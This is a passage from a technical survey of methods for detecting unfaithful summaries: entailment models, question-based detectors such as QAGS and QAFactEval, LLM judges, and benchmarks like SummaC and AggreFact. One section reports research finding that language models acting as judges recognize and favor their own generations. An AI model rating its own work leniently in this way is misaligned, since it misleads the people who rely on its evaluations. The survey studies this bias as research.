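| Dependency-arc entailment | 100,000 sentence pairs, mostly from a paraphrasing model | 110 million |
| AlignScore (large version) | 4.7 million from existing datasets | 355 million |
| MiniCheck (best version) | 35,000, of which 14,000 are synthetic | 770 million |
| HHEM-2.1-open | Undisclosed, including RAGTruth | 110 million |

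A detector needs many real errors to benefit from training on them. When Maynez and colleagues fine-tuned their entailment model on their own annotations and again had it choose among four systems' summaries, the share of faithful choices rose only from 31.5% to 31.7%, though they expected larger gains with more data. RAGTruth's word-level labels also make it possible to train detectors that locate errors. LettuceDetect, cited in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), classifies each token as supported or unsupported.

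### Copying and the trade-off with abstraction

A system can get a high score from any of these detectors by copying a sentence from the article. Maynez and colleagues used the first sentence as their example, but any other would work as well, even a photo credit. The detectors measure whether the source supports what is in the summary, not whether the summary includes what matters.

Maynez and colleagues' remedy of using ROUGE alongside entailment works on XSum, where copied sentences get low ROUGE scores. It works much less well on CNN/DailyMail, where copying the first three sentences of an article beat See and colleagues' network on ROUGE. A system that copies could score well on both measures there, so researchers also need to measure how much of a summary is copied.

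Copying also makes smaller improvements hard to interpret. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) measured copying by coverage, the percentage of a summary's words that come from the source. They found that systems with higher coverage got higher average scores from an entailment model, FactCC and the dependency-arc detector. Copied text is more faithful, so these scores aren't necessarily wrong. But a higher score doesn't show whether a system has become better at paraphrasing or just paraphrases less.

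To separate the two, Ladhak and colleagues built control systems. They used Gigaword, a dataset in which systems write a headline from a news story's first sentence, and sorted its training examples into four groups by how much the reference headlines copied. They then fine-tuned a copy of BART on each group. For 200 articles, three people judged whether each system's headline was faithful.

| Training group | Coverage | Judged faithful |
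|---|---|---|
| Least copying | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Second | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Third | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Most copying | 86.9% | 89.2% |

None of these systems had a special method for avoiding errors, so the differences show how much faithfulness a system can gain just by copying more. A new method is an improvement only if it is more faithful than a control system with the same coverage. The next table makes this comparison for four other systems. Its last column gives the control's estimated score, interpolated linearly between the four points above.

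| System | Coverage | Judged faithful | Control at the same coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART trained on all the data | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Loss truncation, which drops the training examples that the model finds least likely | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| Training only on words that the dependency-arc detector accepts | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Ladhak and colleagues' selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% |

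Loss truncation and the dependency-arc method score three to four points higher than ordinary BART, but they also copy more, and neither beats the control. The gaps of about one point between them and the control are too small to mean much with 600 judgments per system. On a second dataset of how-to instructions, the dependency-arc method did beat the control.

The selector takes the headlines from the four control systems, keeps those that a detector accepts as faithful, and picks the one that copies least. Its headlines were slightly more faithful than ordinary BART's and copied much less. The detector was a version of FactCC that Ladhak and colleagues fine-tuned on human judgments, because the original, trained only on artificial errors, did not work well on their data.

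A better detector could improve the results. When Ladhak and colleagues used the human judgments themselves to choose among the four headlines, 98% of the judgments on the chosen headlines were "faithful", with a coverage of only 63.6%. The 98% is an upper limit, since the same judgments both selected and graded the headlines. Still, for most articles, at least one of the four systems had written a faithful headline without copying heavily.

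## Detectors that ask questions of the summary and the source

Entailment models check a summary's statements directly, while another family of detectors first turns the statements into questions. If a summary is faithful, a question about it should get the same answer from the summary and from the source. For the false sentence "The gunman stopped the teacher", one question would be "Who stopped the teacher?" The summary's answer is "the gunman", but the source contains no answer because nobody stopped the teacher.

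### How QAGS works

Wang and colleagues built an early detector of this kind, QAGS (Question Answering and Generation for Summarization), and described it in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*. It scores a summary in five steps:

1. A language-processing program picks ten names and noun phrases from the summary as possible answers.
2. A version of BART, trained on questions that people wrote about CNN articles, generates ten questions for each possible answer.
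3. A filter removes duplicates, very short questions and questions that the summary doesn't seem to answer. QAGS keeps the 20 most probable questions that remain.
4. A BERT model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source. It answers by copying a passage from the text, or it returns no answer.
5. QAGS compares each pair of answers by the words they share, using the same F1 formula as ROUGE-1, and averages the results.

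Wang and colleagues show the questions for a summary of a news article about a knife attack. In the article, Usman Khan stabbed several people at Fishmongers' Hall in London, and a member of the public sprayed him with a fire extinguisher. In the summary, "a man named Faisal Khan" entered a Cambridge University building and attacked people with a knife and a fire extinguisher.

| Question | Answer from the article | Answer from the summary | F1 |
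|---|---|---|---|
| What did the attacker have? | a large knife | a knife and a fire extinguisher | 0.33 |
| When did the attack take place? | Friday | Friday afternoon | 0.67 |
| What is the attacker's name? | Usman Khan | Faisal Khan | 0.50 |
| Where did the attack take place? | Fishmongers' Hall | Cambridge University building | 0 |

(The F1 values ignore "a", as is usual when comparing answers.)

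The average score for these four questions is 0.38, low enough to suggest an unfaithful summary. The table also shows that word overlap is a crude measure, since the answer with the wrong first name still gets half credit for the matching surname.

### How well QAGS tracks human judgments

To test QAGS, Wang and colleagues collected human labels for 235 CNN/DailyMail summaries by the Bottom-Up system and 239 XSum summaries by BART. Three online workers judged whether each summary sentence was consistent with the article. A summary's score was the share of its sentences that a majority judged consistent. Workers struggled with XSum because the articles' opening sentences had been removed, along with facts that appeared only there, so the researchers restored those sentences for both the workers and QAGS. Agreement between workers, corrected for chance, was still only 0.34 on XSum, compared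 with 0.51 on CNN/DailyMail.

The table shows each method's Pearson correlation with the human scores.

| Method | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| BERTScore | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| QAGS | 0.55 | 0.17 |

QAGS correlated best with the human scores on both datasets. Each dataset's summaries came from a single system, so differences between systems can't explain these correlations, though they inflate some other results. But the XSum correlation is very weak, with QAGS accounting for about 3% of the variation in the human scores, compared with 30% on CNN/DailyMail.

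On CNN/DailyMail, the correlation rose from 0.42 with five questions to 0.55 with 20, but only to 0.58 with 50. Wang and colleagues also tried QAGS on the 373 pairs of correct and incorrect sentences that Falke and colleagues had given to crowd workers. QAGS scored the correct sentence higher in 72.1% of the pairs and FactCC did so in 70.0%, while the workers chose the correct sentence in 84%.

Wang and colleagues then checked 400 of the XSum questions and their answers by hand. About 9% of the questions were nonsense. The most common problem was wrong answers from the article: 32.5% of them were wrong, even though the article may have contained the right answer. In another 8% of cases, both answers were correct but had too few words in common. For example, a summary about mummified birds led to the question "Where were the birds found?" The article's answer was "six separate catacombs" and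 the summary's was "ancient Egypt". These share no words, so the F1 was 0.

### FEQA and QuestEval

FEQA appeared in the same year as QAGS and works similarly. It hides a name or noun phrase in a summary sentence and uses BART to turn the rest into a question, so that "Sally was born in 1958" becomes "When was Sally born?" The hidden phrase is the summary's answer, so FEQA only has to find an answer in the source.

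In one example, an article named Ross Wallace and Steven Reid as soccer players who could return from injury, but the summary named Dean Marney and Steven Reid. FEQA's question was awkward ("Who and Steven Reid could return for the premier league match?"), but it exposed the error because the answer from the article was Ross Wallace.

*FEQA* reports Pearson correlations with human judgments of 0.32 on CNN/DailyMail sentences and 0.26 on XSum sentences. The test left out sentences copied from the source, which are easy to get right. No other method in the study, including an older entailment model, correlated significantly with human judgments on XSum.

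QAGS and FEQA both generate questions about names and noun phrases, so they can easily miss an error in a verb. This probably explains why, in Gabriel and colleagues' test with inserted errors, FEQA's scores changed a lot when names were swapped but only slightly when verbs were negated or adjectives were reversed.

*QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) generates one set of questions from the summary, as QAGS does, and adds a second set from the source. The first set measures precision, or how much of the summary the source supports. The second measures recall, or how much of the source's important content the summary includes. A separate model gives more weight to source questions that a human-written summary would probably answer. The final score combines precision and recall in the same way as F1.

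A recall question counts as answered if the summary seems to contain any answer, right or wrong. On SummEval's summaries, the combined score had a correlation of 0.42 with consistency, compared with 0.18 for ROUGE-1 with 11 references and 0.20 for Scialom and colleagues' version of QAGS. The questions from the summary did better alone, with 0.47 on SummEval and 0.33 on the QAGS sample from XSum, where the combined score had 0.29. Adding questions from the source improved the correlation with relevance but made the score worse at finding factual errors.

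### Which component matters most

These detectors differ in several ways at once, so their results don't show which choices matter. *QAFactEval* started with the best combination of components it had found, which had a balanced accuracy of 77.5% on a set of human-labeled summaries, and changed one component at a time. The table shows the worst alternative for each component.

| Component | Best choice | Worst alternative | Balanced accuracy with the alternative |
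|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing answers | All noun phrases | Names only | 66.4% |
| Generating questions | BART, trained to turn statements into questions | A smaller T5 model, trained on questions about Wikipedia | 67.0% |
| Unanswerable questions | Drop those the summary can't answer; score 0 if the source can't | Neither rule | 67.4% |
| Comparing answers | A model trained on human ratings of answers | Exact match | 68.4% |
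| Answering questions | A large extractive model | A smaller model that writes its own answers | 75.7% |

For four of the five components, a poor choice could lower performance by about ten points. The choice of question-answering model mattered least. But the size of each drop depends on how poor the alternative is. Using only names did badly because the average summary contained three names but more than ten noun phrases. The test of the question-answering model was also incomplete, because the same large model always decided whether a question had an answer. *QAFactEval* stresses question generation and the handling of unanswerable questions.

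The best question generator wrote long questions that repeated much of the summary's wording, though it was not the most fluent. Its questions averaged about 17 words or word pieces, compared with about 10 for the others. For a summary about a soccer pundit, it produced "What is Paul Merson not happy with to the England squad last week?" The wording is clumsy, but the details led the answering model to the right passage. The more natural "What is Paul Merson not happy with?" led to an answer that didn't match.

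On the six test datasets in the SummaC benchmark, the best combination reached an average balanced accuracy of 77.8%, compared with 68.2% for QuestEval and 75.7% for the best entailment method. A version that added SummaC's entailment scores and some training on human labels reached 79.5%. QAFactEval also outperformed QAGS on its own data, with correlations of 0.68 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.44 on XSum.

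### The 0.044 correlation

Maynez and colleagues, by contrast, found that a question-based score had a Spearman correlation of only 0.044 with faithfulness on their XSum annotations, lower than ROUGE-1's and about a tenth of the entailment classifier's. Its correlation with truth was 0.027.

One method generated questions and answers from each summary, then measured how often a question-answering model gave the same answers from the article. The method produced only about 1.5 questions per machine-written summary, so a single answer could decide a summary's score. For all four systems, the model's answers from the article matched those from the summary on only 20% to 23% of the questions.

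Maynez and colleagues suggest three reasons for the weak correlation. The question generator was trained on human-written text, so it probably produced poor questions from machine-written summaries, and its errors added to those of the other models. The questions could also contain errors from the summary. Finally, the reading model sometimes found the right answer by luck, so matching answers did not mean that the summary was faithful.

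In one example, a summary stated that a coal mine in South Yorkshire had collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine". Annotators had marked part of this sentence as unsupported. The question was "What type of mine has collapsed?", and the answer from both the summary and the source was "coal". The question presupposes the collapse and covers only the type of mine, so the matching answers don't show that a mine collapsed or why.

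XSum is a hard test for these methods because most of its summaries contain unsupported additions, which easily get into the questions. Still, question-based scores can do better than 0.044 on these annotations. *QAFactEval* reports Pearson correlations of 0.45 for QuestEval and 0.29 for its own method on the same dataset. These are a different type of coefficient from the 0.044, so they are not directly comparable, but the gap suggests that the design of Maynez and colleagues' score was part of the problem.

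### Why these methods lost ground

Question-based detectors were attractive partly because a mismatched answer should show which words are wrong. *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization* (Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett, 2022) tested this with summaries in which people had marked the unsupported words. Both QuestEval and QAFactEval were worse at locating errors than a simple program that flagged nouns, numbers and similar words missing from the article.

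The main cause was that the questions repeated errors from the summary. Suppose a summary correctly states that someone collects matchbox labels but invents the detail that he has done so for 15 years. A question about the labels might be "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" The article doesn't mention that period, so even a perfect answering model should return no answer. The detector then wrongly flags "matchbox labels" as an error. In unfaithful XSum summaries from one dataset, 93% of QAFactEval's questions contained an unsupported addition.

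These errors distort the summary's overall score less, because they occur only in summaries that are already unfaithful. If the answering model marks such a question as unanswerable from the source, the low score is correct. In Maynez and colleagues' examples, the model wrongly found a matching answer.

Kamoi and colleagues also had people write the questions instead of a question generator, collecting 2,186 questions of different lengths for 150 summaries. These questions were no better at locating errors than the automatic ones. Long questions repeated the summary's errors, while short ones could be ambiguous. For a summary that mentioned heavy rain in Cambridgeshire, "Where was there heavy rain?" could also get the answer "Norfolk and Lincolnshire" from the article. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that better models would not solve the problem and recommended entailment instead. They pointed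 out that a question containing nearly all of a sentence is already close to an entailment test, but with an extra step in which the answers may fail to match.

Later detectors mostly check the summary's statements directly, which is cheaper than running separate models to write, answer and compare questions. In *MiniCheck*'s tests on ten datasets, QAFactEval averaged 66.5% balanced accuracy, compared with 74.7% for MiniCheck, and cost nearly eight times as much to run.

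Recent papers reflect this change. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, describe QAGS and QAFactEval in their review of methods, but identify LLM judges and programs that split text into claims as the tools in routine use. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) measures consistency with four methods that all split summaries into claims. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, left out question-based scores because these take a lot of computation and one of their datasets had no suitable question generator.

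Some researchers still use this approach. *QFS-Composer* (2026), a paper on summarization in low-resource languages, includes QAGS and QuestEval among its evaluation methods. *LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to write and answer the questions, so there is no need to train separate models. When the answers from the summary and the source differ, a language model revises the summary using the question and the source's answer.

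On the QAGS sample from CNN/DailyMail, the better of the two models reached a Kendall correlation of 0.31 with the human scores, compared with 0.17 for QuestEval. On the XSum sample, the correlation rose only from 0.18 to 0.20.

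## Language models as judges of factual consistency

The detectors described so far depend on models trained for a particular task. A general-purpose language model needs only written instructions to check a summary, and researchers call a model used this way an LLM judge. In one common procedure, the judge reads the source and gives a verdict on the whole summary. In the other, a model first splits the summary into claims, and the judge then checks each one.

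### Verdicts on whole summaries

Luo, Xie and Ananiadou (2023) tested the simplest version of this approach in *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization*. They gave ChatGPT an article and a summary, told it to "Decide if the following summary is consistent with the corresponding article", and added that the article must support all the information in the summary. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, while the other asked the model to explain its reasoning step by step before answering. They counted answers such as "mostly consistent" as a no.

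The table shows balanced accuracy on the six datasets of the SummaC benchmark, with the trained version of SummaC for comparison.

| Dataset | Yes or no only | With reasoning | SummaC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falke and colleagues | 63.3% | 74.3% | 64.7% |
| Maynez and colleagues | 64.7% | 63.1% | 66.4% |
| Polytope | 56.9% | 61.4% | 62.7% |
| FactCC | 74.7% | 79.5% | 89.5% |
| SummEval | 76.5% | 83.3% | 81.7% |
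| FRANK | 80.9% | 82.6% | 81.6% |
| Average | 69.5% | 74.0% | 74.4% |

With reasoning, ChatGPT was about as accurate as SummaC on average, even though it had no training for the task and SummaC's cutoff score was tuned separately for each dataset.

ChatGPT's main fault was leniency. On five of the six datasets, it accepted more than 95% of the consistent summaries but missed many of the inconsistent ones. One article reported that half of a rental company's income came from people on welfare payments. The summary left out "half of", which implied that all the income came from them, and ChatGPT accepted it. When it had to choose between this sentence and a correct one, it chose the correct one and explained what was missing from the other. On Falke and colleagues' 373 sentence pairs, it made the right choice 85.2% of the time, slightly more often than the crowd workers. But someone checking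 a new summary has no correct version to compare it with.

Luo and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT relied on similar wording, since most of the faulty summaries closely resembled sentences in the article. They also found that the model often gave its verdict before its reasoning, despite the instructions. Language models write one word at a time, so an explanation that comes after the verdict can't affect it. The model could also apply the wrong standard. It gave an accurate one-sentence summary about the soccer pundit Paul Merson 1 out of 10 for consistency because the summary left out other facts, although three experts had each given it 5 out of 5.

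### The FACTS Grounding prompt

Later prompts require evidence for each sentence. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe one such prompt in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, which presents Google's public ranking of language models. The models respond to requests using only the document provided, which can be up to 32,000 tokens long. The requests are for summaries, answers to questions or rewrites of the text.

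The judge labels each sentence of a response as supported, unsupported, contradictory or needing no support, such as a greeting. It must quote the passage that supports or contradicts the sentence, and a supporting passage must fully entail the sentence. Under the prompt, the judge must be very strict and may use outside knowledge only if it is trivial. In the prompt's example, the document contains only the facts that apples are red fruits and bananas are yellow fruits, so the sentence "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is unsupported. A response counts as inaccurate if even one sentence is unsupported or contradictory.

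Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts on about 400 human-labeled responses. The table shows four of the results for GPT-4o, calculated from the published error rates.

| Prompt | Inaccurate responses caught | Accurate responses accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict after step-by-step reasoning | 6% | 99% | 53% |
| Sentence labels, less strict wording | 47% | 88% | 68% |
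| Sentence labels, strict wording | 68% | 83% | 75% |
| Strict wording with a second check | 82% | 61% | 72% |

The single-verdict prompt was nearly useless, even though it asked for reasoning. Its plain accuracy was still higher than the strict prompt's (85% against 81%), because most of the responses being judged were accurate.

No prompt was best for every judge. The strict prompt worked well for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 35% of the accurate responses with it, so Jacovi and colleagues used a different prompt for Claude. These three models are the ranking's judges. Each judge's score for a model is the percentage of that model's responses the judge accepts, and the model's overall score is the average of the three.

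A model could score well by writing something too vague to be wrong. For example, a model asked for the main reasons a company's revenue fell might answer only that the company "faced challenges". The three judges therefore also check whether a response meets the request, and the response fails if all three find that it doesn't. This check lowered scores by 1% to 5%.

Newer judges are still sensitive to the prompt. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes an updated ranking with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges. The published precision and recall imply that GPT-5 caught 28% of inaccurate responses and accepted 93% of accurate ones with the original prompt. With a slightly modified prompt, it caught 68% and accepted 73%. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-5-mini's agreement with the reference labels (kappa) was 0.19 with one prompt and 0.65 with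 another. Error rates from two LLM judges are therefore hard to compare unless the prompts are the same.

### What the judge needs to read

An LLM judge can also work without the source, or with a reference summary in its place. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested these options in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On 1,100 human-labeled claims, the three judges had a balanced accuracy of 57% to 59% when they read only the claim, and 78% to 80% when they also read the source. Providing the source made far more difference than switching from the cheapest judge to the most expensive, which cost 10 to 17 times as much.

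When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged sentences from FRANK's news summaries without seeing the article, it flagged 93% of the sentences with errors but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged only 31% of the correct sentences, and its balanced accuracy rose from 57% to 77%. Giving it a reference summary instead of the article brought no improvement (55% balanced accuracy). Giving it both undid 82% of the article's gain in precision, the share of flagged sentences that contained errors. The judge probably treated differences from the reference as errors, as reference-based metrics do.

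Seeing the article helped the judge much less when the document was long. In one test on long-document summaries, it raised balanced accuracy only from 68.9% to 70.0%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge could not make use of such a long source. *DocScope* (2026) reports better results, with high agreement between models and human labels on the factual consistency of answers about long documents. Kappa was 0.79 for GPT-5.5, 0.78 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.88 for Qwen3.6-Plus.

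### Splitting a summary into claims

A single verdict on a summary doesn't show how much of it is wrong. The best-known alternative is FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. A language model splits a text into short claims that each state one fact, and the score is

score = supported claims ÷ all claims

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* uses FActScore to check claims against outside knowledge. To measure faithfulness, the judge checks them against the source instead.

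An example from Tamber and colleagues shows how splitting works. A CNN article reported that an explosion at a chemical plant in Zhangzhou, China, had hurt six people. The language model Grok-3 summarized the article, and one of its sentences described the plant as "previously the site of a 2013 explosion with no casualties or leaks". According to the same sentence, the plant was relocated from Xiamen to its current remote location because of pollution concerns and a public backlash in 2007. This sentence could be split into five claims:

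| Claim | Information in the article | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| The Zhangzhou plant had an explosion in 2013. | An explosion hit it in July 2013. | Yes |
| The plant's 2013 explosion caused no casualties or leaks. | There were no reports of casualties or toxic leaks. | No |
| The Zhangzhou plant was moved from Xiamen. | It was planned for Xiamen. | No |
| The plant's current location is remote. | The location is more remote than Xiamen. | Yes |
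| Pollution concerns and a public backlash in 2007 led to the relocation. | The backlash over pollution prompted the relocation. | Yes |

The score is 3/5, or 0.6. It depends partly on how the model splits the sentence. If the first two claims were combined into one, that claim would be unsupported and the score would be 2/4, or 0.5. It also depends on how strict the judge is, since a lenient one might accept "no casualties" for "no reports of casualties".

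A badly split claim can lose context it needs. Suppose the second claim were just "The explosion caused no casualties or leaks." The article describes two explosions, and the recent one hurt six people, so the judge could find a contradiction that isn't in the summary. Lost context can also hide an error. If a summary wrongly stated that the 2013 explosion had hurt six people, the claim "The explosion hurt six people" would pass.

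To avoid this, the model has to write each claim so that it makes sense alone, with names in place of pronouns and any dates that matter. But this can hide errors. If a summary contains an unclear "they" and the model replaces it with the right name, the judge won't see the error. Splitting can also remove a false connection between two facts. If a summary wrongly says the backlash caused the explosion, the source could still support separate claims about the backlash and the explosion.

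As with MiniCheck, splitting a summary into claims does not reliably make an LLM judge's verdicts more accurate. In Tamber and colleagues' tests on four datasets, GPT-4o averaged 73.0% balanced accuracy when it checked lists of claims and about 77% when it judged whole summaries. The prompts also differed, so splitting may not be the only reason for the gap. Splitting is useful mainly because it shows a reader which statement to check.

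### FaithJudge

Tamber and colleagues' own method, FaithJudge, gives the judge examples of errors that people have found in other summaries of the same article. The examples come from FaithBench, a dataset of difficult cases in which annotators checked ten language models' summaries of 75 articles. To assess a summary, the judge receives the article, the other nine summaries and the annotators' notes on those nine. In the notes, the annotators marked each unsupported passage, identified the relevant part of the article and classified the passage as unwanted, benign (true but not in the article) or questionable.

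The table compares balanced accuracy on FaithBench with and without these examples. The judge without examples used the FACTS Grounding prompt.

| Judge | Without examples | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high (OpenAI) | 68.8% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| Llama-3.3 70B (Meta) | 66.6% | 77.5% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 55.2% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.1 8B (Meta) | 60.9% | 60.8% |

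The 68.8% is also the study's best result for a judge without examples. With examples, the larger models improved by 11 to 18 percentage points, but the smallest did not improve. With the best judge, FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted content and accepted 176 of the 203 consistent ones.

These figures leave out summaries that the annotators labeled benign or questionable. When Tamber and colleagues counted those as inconsistent, the best judge's balanced accuracy fell to 77.6%, compared with 65.2% without examples. The gain from examples was also smaller on news summaries from RAGTruth, where balanced accuracy rose from 80.3% to 84.9%.

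The examples mainly make the judge stricter. As Tamber and colleagues added examples, the judge caught more of the faulty summaries and accepted slightly fewer of the consistent ones. The examples may help because different models make similar mistakes with the same article, or because they show how strict the annotators were. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

FaithJudge also ranked the ten models more accurately than Vectara's older HHEM leaderboard. It put 39 of the 45 pairs of models in the same order as the annotators, compared with 29 for the older leaderboard.

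The drawback is that people must annotate several summaries of an article before FaithJudge can assess a new one. FaithBench required annotations for 750 summaries. With those annotations, FaithJudge can test any number of new models on the same articles, which suits a leaderboard. It can't check a summary of today's news unless people have already annotated other summaries of the same story.

### Judges that assess their own summaries

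Language models can favor their own text. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) asked models to choose between their own summary of a news article and another one. It also trained models to recognize their own summaries and found that recognition and preference tended to change together. In one series of tests on XSum, the recognition score rose from 0.63 to 0.90 with more training, and the preference score rose from 0.62 to 0.90. In another series, both fell. These tests did not measure whether a model overlooked its own factual errors.

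Jacovi and colleagues found that models rated their own responses 3.23% higher on average, but other studies found exceptions. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated its own summaries, while Llama-3.1-70B underrated its own. When Tamber and colleagues had o3-mini-high and Gemini 2.0 Flash judge their own and each other's responses, each model flagged more of its own responses than of the other's.

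One remedy is to exclude each model's verdicts on its own work, but this can distort the results if some judges are stricter than others. The table shows the percentage of responses that each FACTS Grounding judge accepted on the public half of the benchmark. The last column, which is not part of the official ranking, leaves out each model's rating of itself.

| Model assessed | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | GPT-4o as judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | Average of three | Average without its own rating |
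|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.2 | 76.0 | 83.6 | 83.3 | 79.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.4 | 72.7 | 87.7 | 82.9 | 80.6 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 71.7 | 79.2 | 79.2 | 83.0 |

GPT-4o moves from last place to first only because it is the strictest judge and no longer rates itself. Its low ratings still lower the other two models' averages.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* largely avoids this problem by averaging rankings, which a judge's overall strictness doesn't affect. Five recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both wrote and judged summaries, but each model's summaries were ranked using only the other four judges' verdicts. For some models and some qualities, adding a model's verdicts on its own summaries reversed the result of the comparison with human-written ones.

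Another option is to use judges that are not among the models being assessed. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) did this for 28 models and found that three different judges ranked them similarly. But agreement between judges is reassuring only if they don't all make the same mistakes.

### Errors that judges share

Panels of judges work best when their members make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven model families on entailment between short texts. Each of the 1,000 items in the main test had labels from 100 people, and a judge was wrong if it disagreed with the most common label. Kohli measured the correlation between the errors of every pair of judges, then estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

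effective judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would have been expected to do this on fewer than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings.

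More accurate models can share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. Their errors were about as strongly correlated as those of three Gemini models, so using models from different companies did not help much. Adding smaller open models made the panel more independent but slightly lowered the accuracy of its majority vote, from 93.3% to 91.5%.

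Voting has had mixed results for summaries too. On FaithBench, a majority vote that included o3-mini-high was less accurate than o3-mini-high alone (80.2% against 84.0%). On the RAGTruth summaries, a vote among three judges of similar quality reached 88.0%, about three points above the best single judge.

These studies compare judges with one another, so they are only indirect evidence that judges misread the same passages as the summarizers they assess. But if models from different companies do misread the same passages, a judge may well accept an error made by another company's summarizer. Excluding self-ratings or adding more judges would not catch such an error. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking the judges against a small set of human-labeled examples, which can reveal errors that all of them make.

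## How detectors perform against human labels

To test a detector, researchers run it on summaries that people have labeled and count how often its result matches the label. Most detectors give each summary a score, so researchers need a cutoff below which a summary counts as unfaithful. They usually choose the cutoff that works best on one part of the labeled data (the validation set) and report balanced accuracy on the rest (the test set).

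Another measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), needs no cutoff. It is the probability that a randomly chosen faithful summary scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one, so guessing gives 50%. Suppose two faithful summaries score 0.9 and 0.4, and two unfaithful ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The faithful summary scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 75%. But checking new summaries still requires a cutoff, and a poorly chosen one can cause many mistakes even when the AUC is high.

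### The benchmark collections

Early studies tested detectors on different data and with different measures. Laban and colleagues built the SummaC benchmark to make results comparable. It combines six sets of human-labeled news summaries and reduces every label to faithful or unfaithful. Because the share of faithful summaries ranges from 7% to 91% across the sets, they scored detectors by balanced accuracy.

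Some detectors did much worse on unfamiliar data. FactCC scored 75.9% on the human-labeled summaries from its own paper, but only 57.6% on Maynez and colleagues' XSum summaries and 59.4% on FRANK. These figures, like the 74.4% average of SummaC's trained version, are somewhat inflated because Laban and colleagues chose a separate cutoff for each dataset. They also found that SummaC checked 433 articles a minute and QuestEval 23.

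*TRUE* (2022) covers 11 datasets, but only five contain summaries. The others contain chatbot responses, claims paired with Wikipedia passages, and pairs of similar sentences. Three detectors did about equally well across nine of the datasets: a large entailment model (average AUC 81.5%), the basic version of SummaC (81.4%) and a question-based detector called Q² (80.7%). Averaging their three scores raised the AUC to 86.0%, so they must make partly different mistakes. BERTScore reached 71.4% and simple word overlap 63.8%, both comparing the text with its source instead of a reference.

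On one set of chatbot responses, word overlap scored 86.4% and beat the three best detectors. The unfaithful responses shared far fewer words with their sources than the faithful ones, so a method could do well on this set without checking any facts.

*TRUE* counts a summary as faithful only if most of its annotators found nothing unsupported in it. Only 10% of Maynez and colleagues' 2,500 XSum summaries meet this standard, compared with about 23% under Maynez and colleagues' own rule.

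Tang and colleagues suspected that detectors had mostly become better at catching the obvious mistakes of outdated summarizers, so they sorted the summaries in their collection, AggreFact, by the age of the system that wrote them. The table shows balanced accuracy on CNN/DailyMail summaries.

| Detector | Systems before the Transformer | Early Transformer systems | BART, PEGASUS and T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
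| QAFactEval | 80.3% | 69.1% | 61.6% |
| SummaC, trained version | 78.9% | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| SummaC, basic version | 76.3% | 76.5% | 63.3% |
| ChatGPT, yes or no only | 74.3% | 64.5% | 66.2% |
| Dependency-arc entailment | 69.7% | 67.9% | 59.4% |
| QuestEval | 65.2% | 64.3% | 63.7% |

QAFactEval was the best detector on summaries from the oldest systems and one of the weakest on those from the newest. Tang and colleagues reported an average drop in detector performance of about ten points from the oldest group to the newest, but their results for all nine methods they tested average out to a drop of nearly 13. A single overall score would have hidden the drop because most of the CNN/DailyMail summaries in the collection come from the oldest systems. XSum summaries did not show the same pattern.

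The ranking also depended on the cutoff. When Tang and colleagues used one cutoff for all the newest CNN/DailyMail summaries, instead of one for each dataset, the trained version of SummaC fell from 70.3% to 61.0%. QuestEval rose from 63.7% to 70.2% and ranked first, although its lead over the other trained detectors was within the margin of error.

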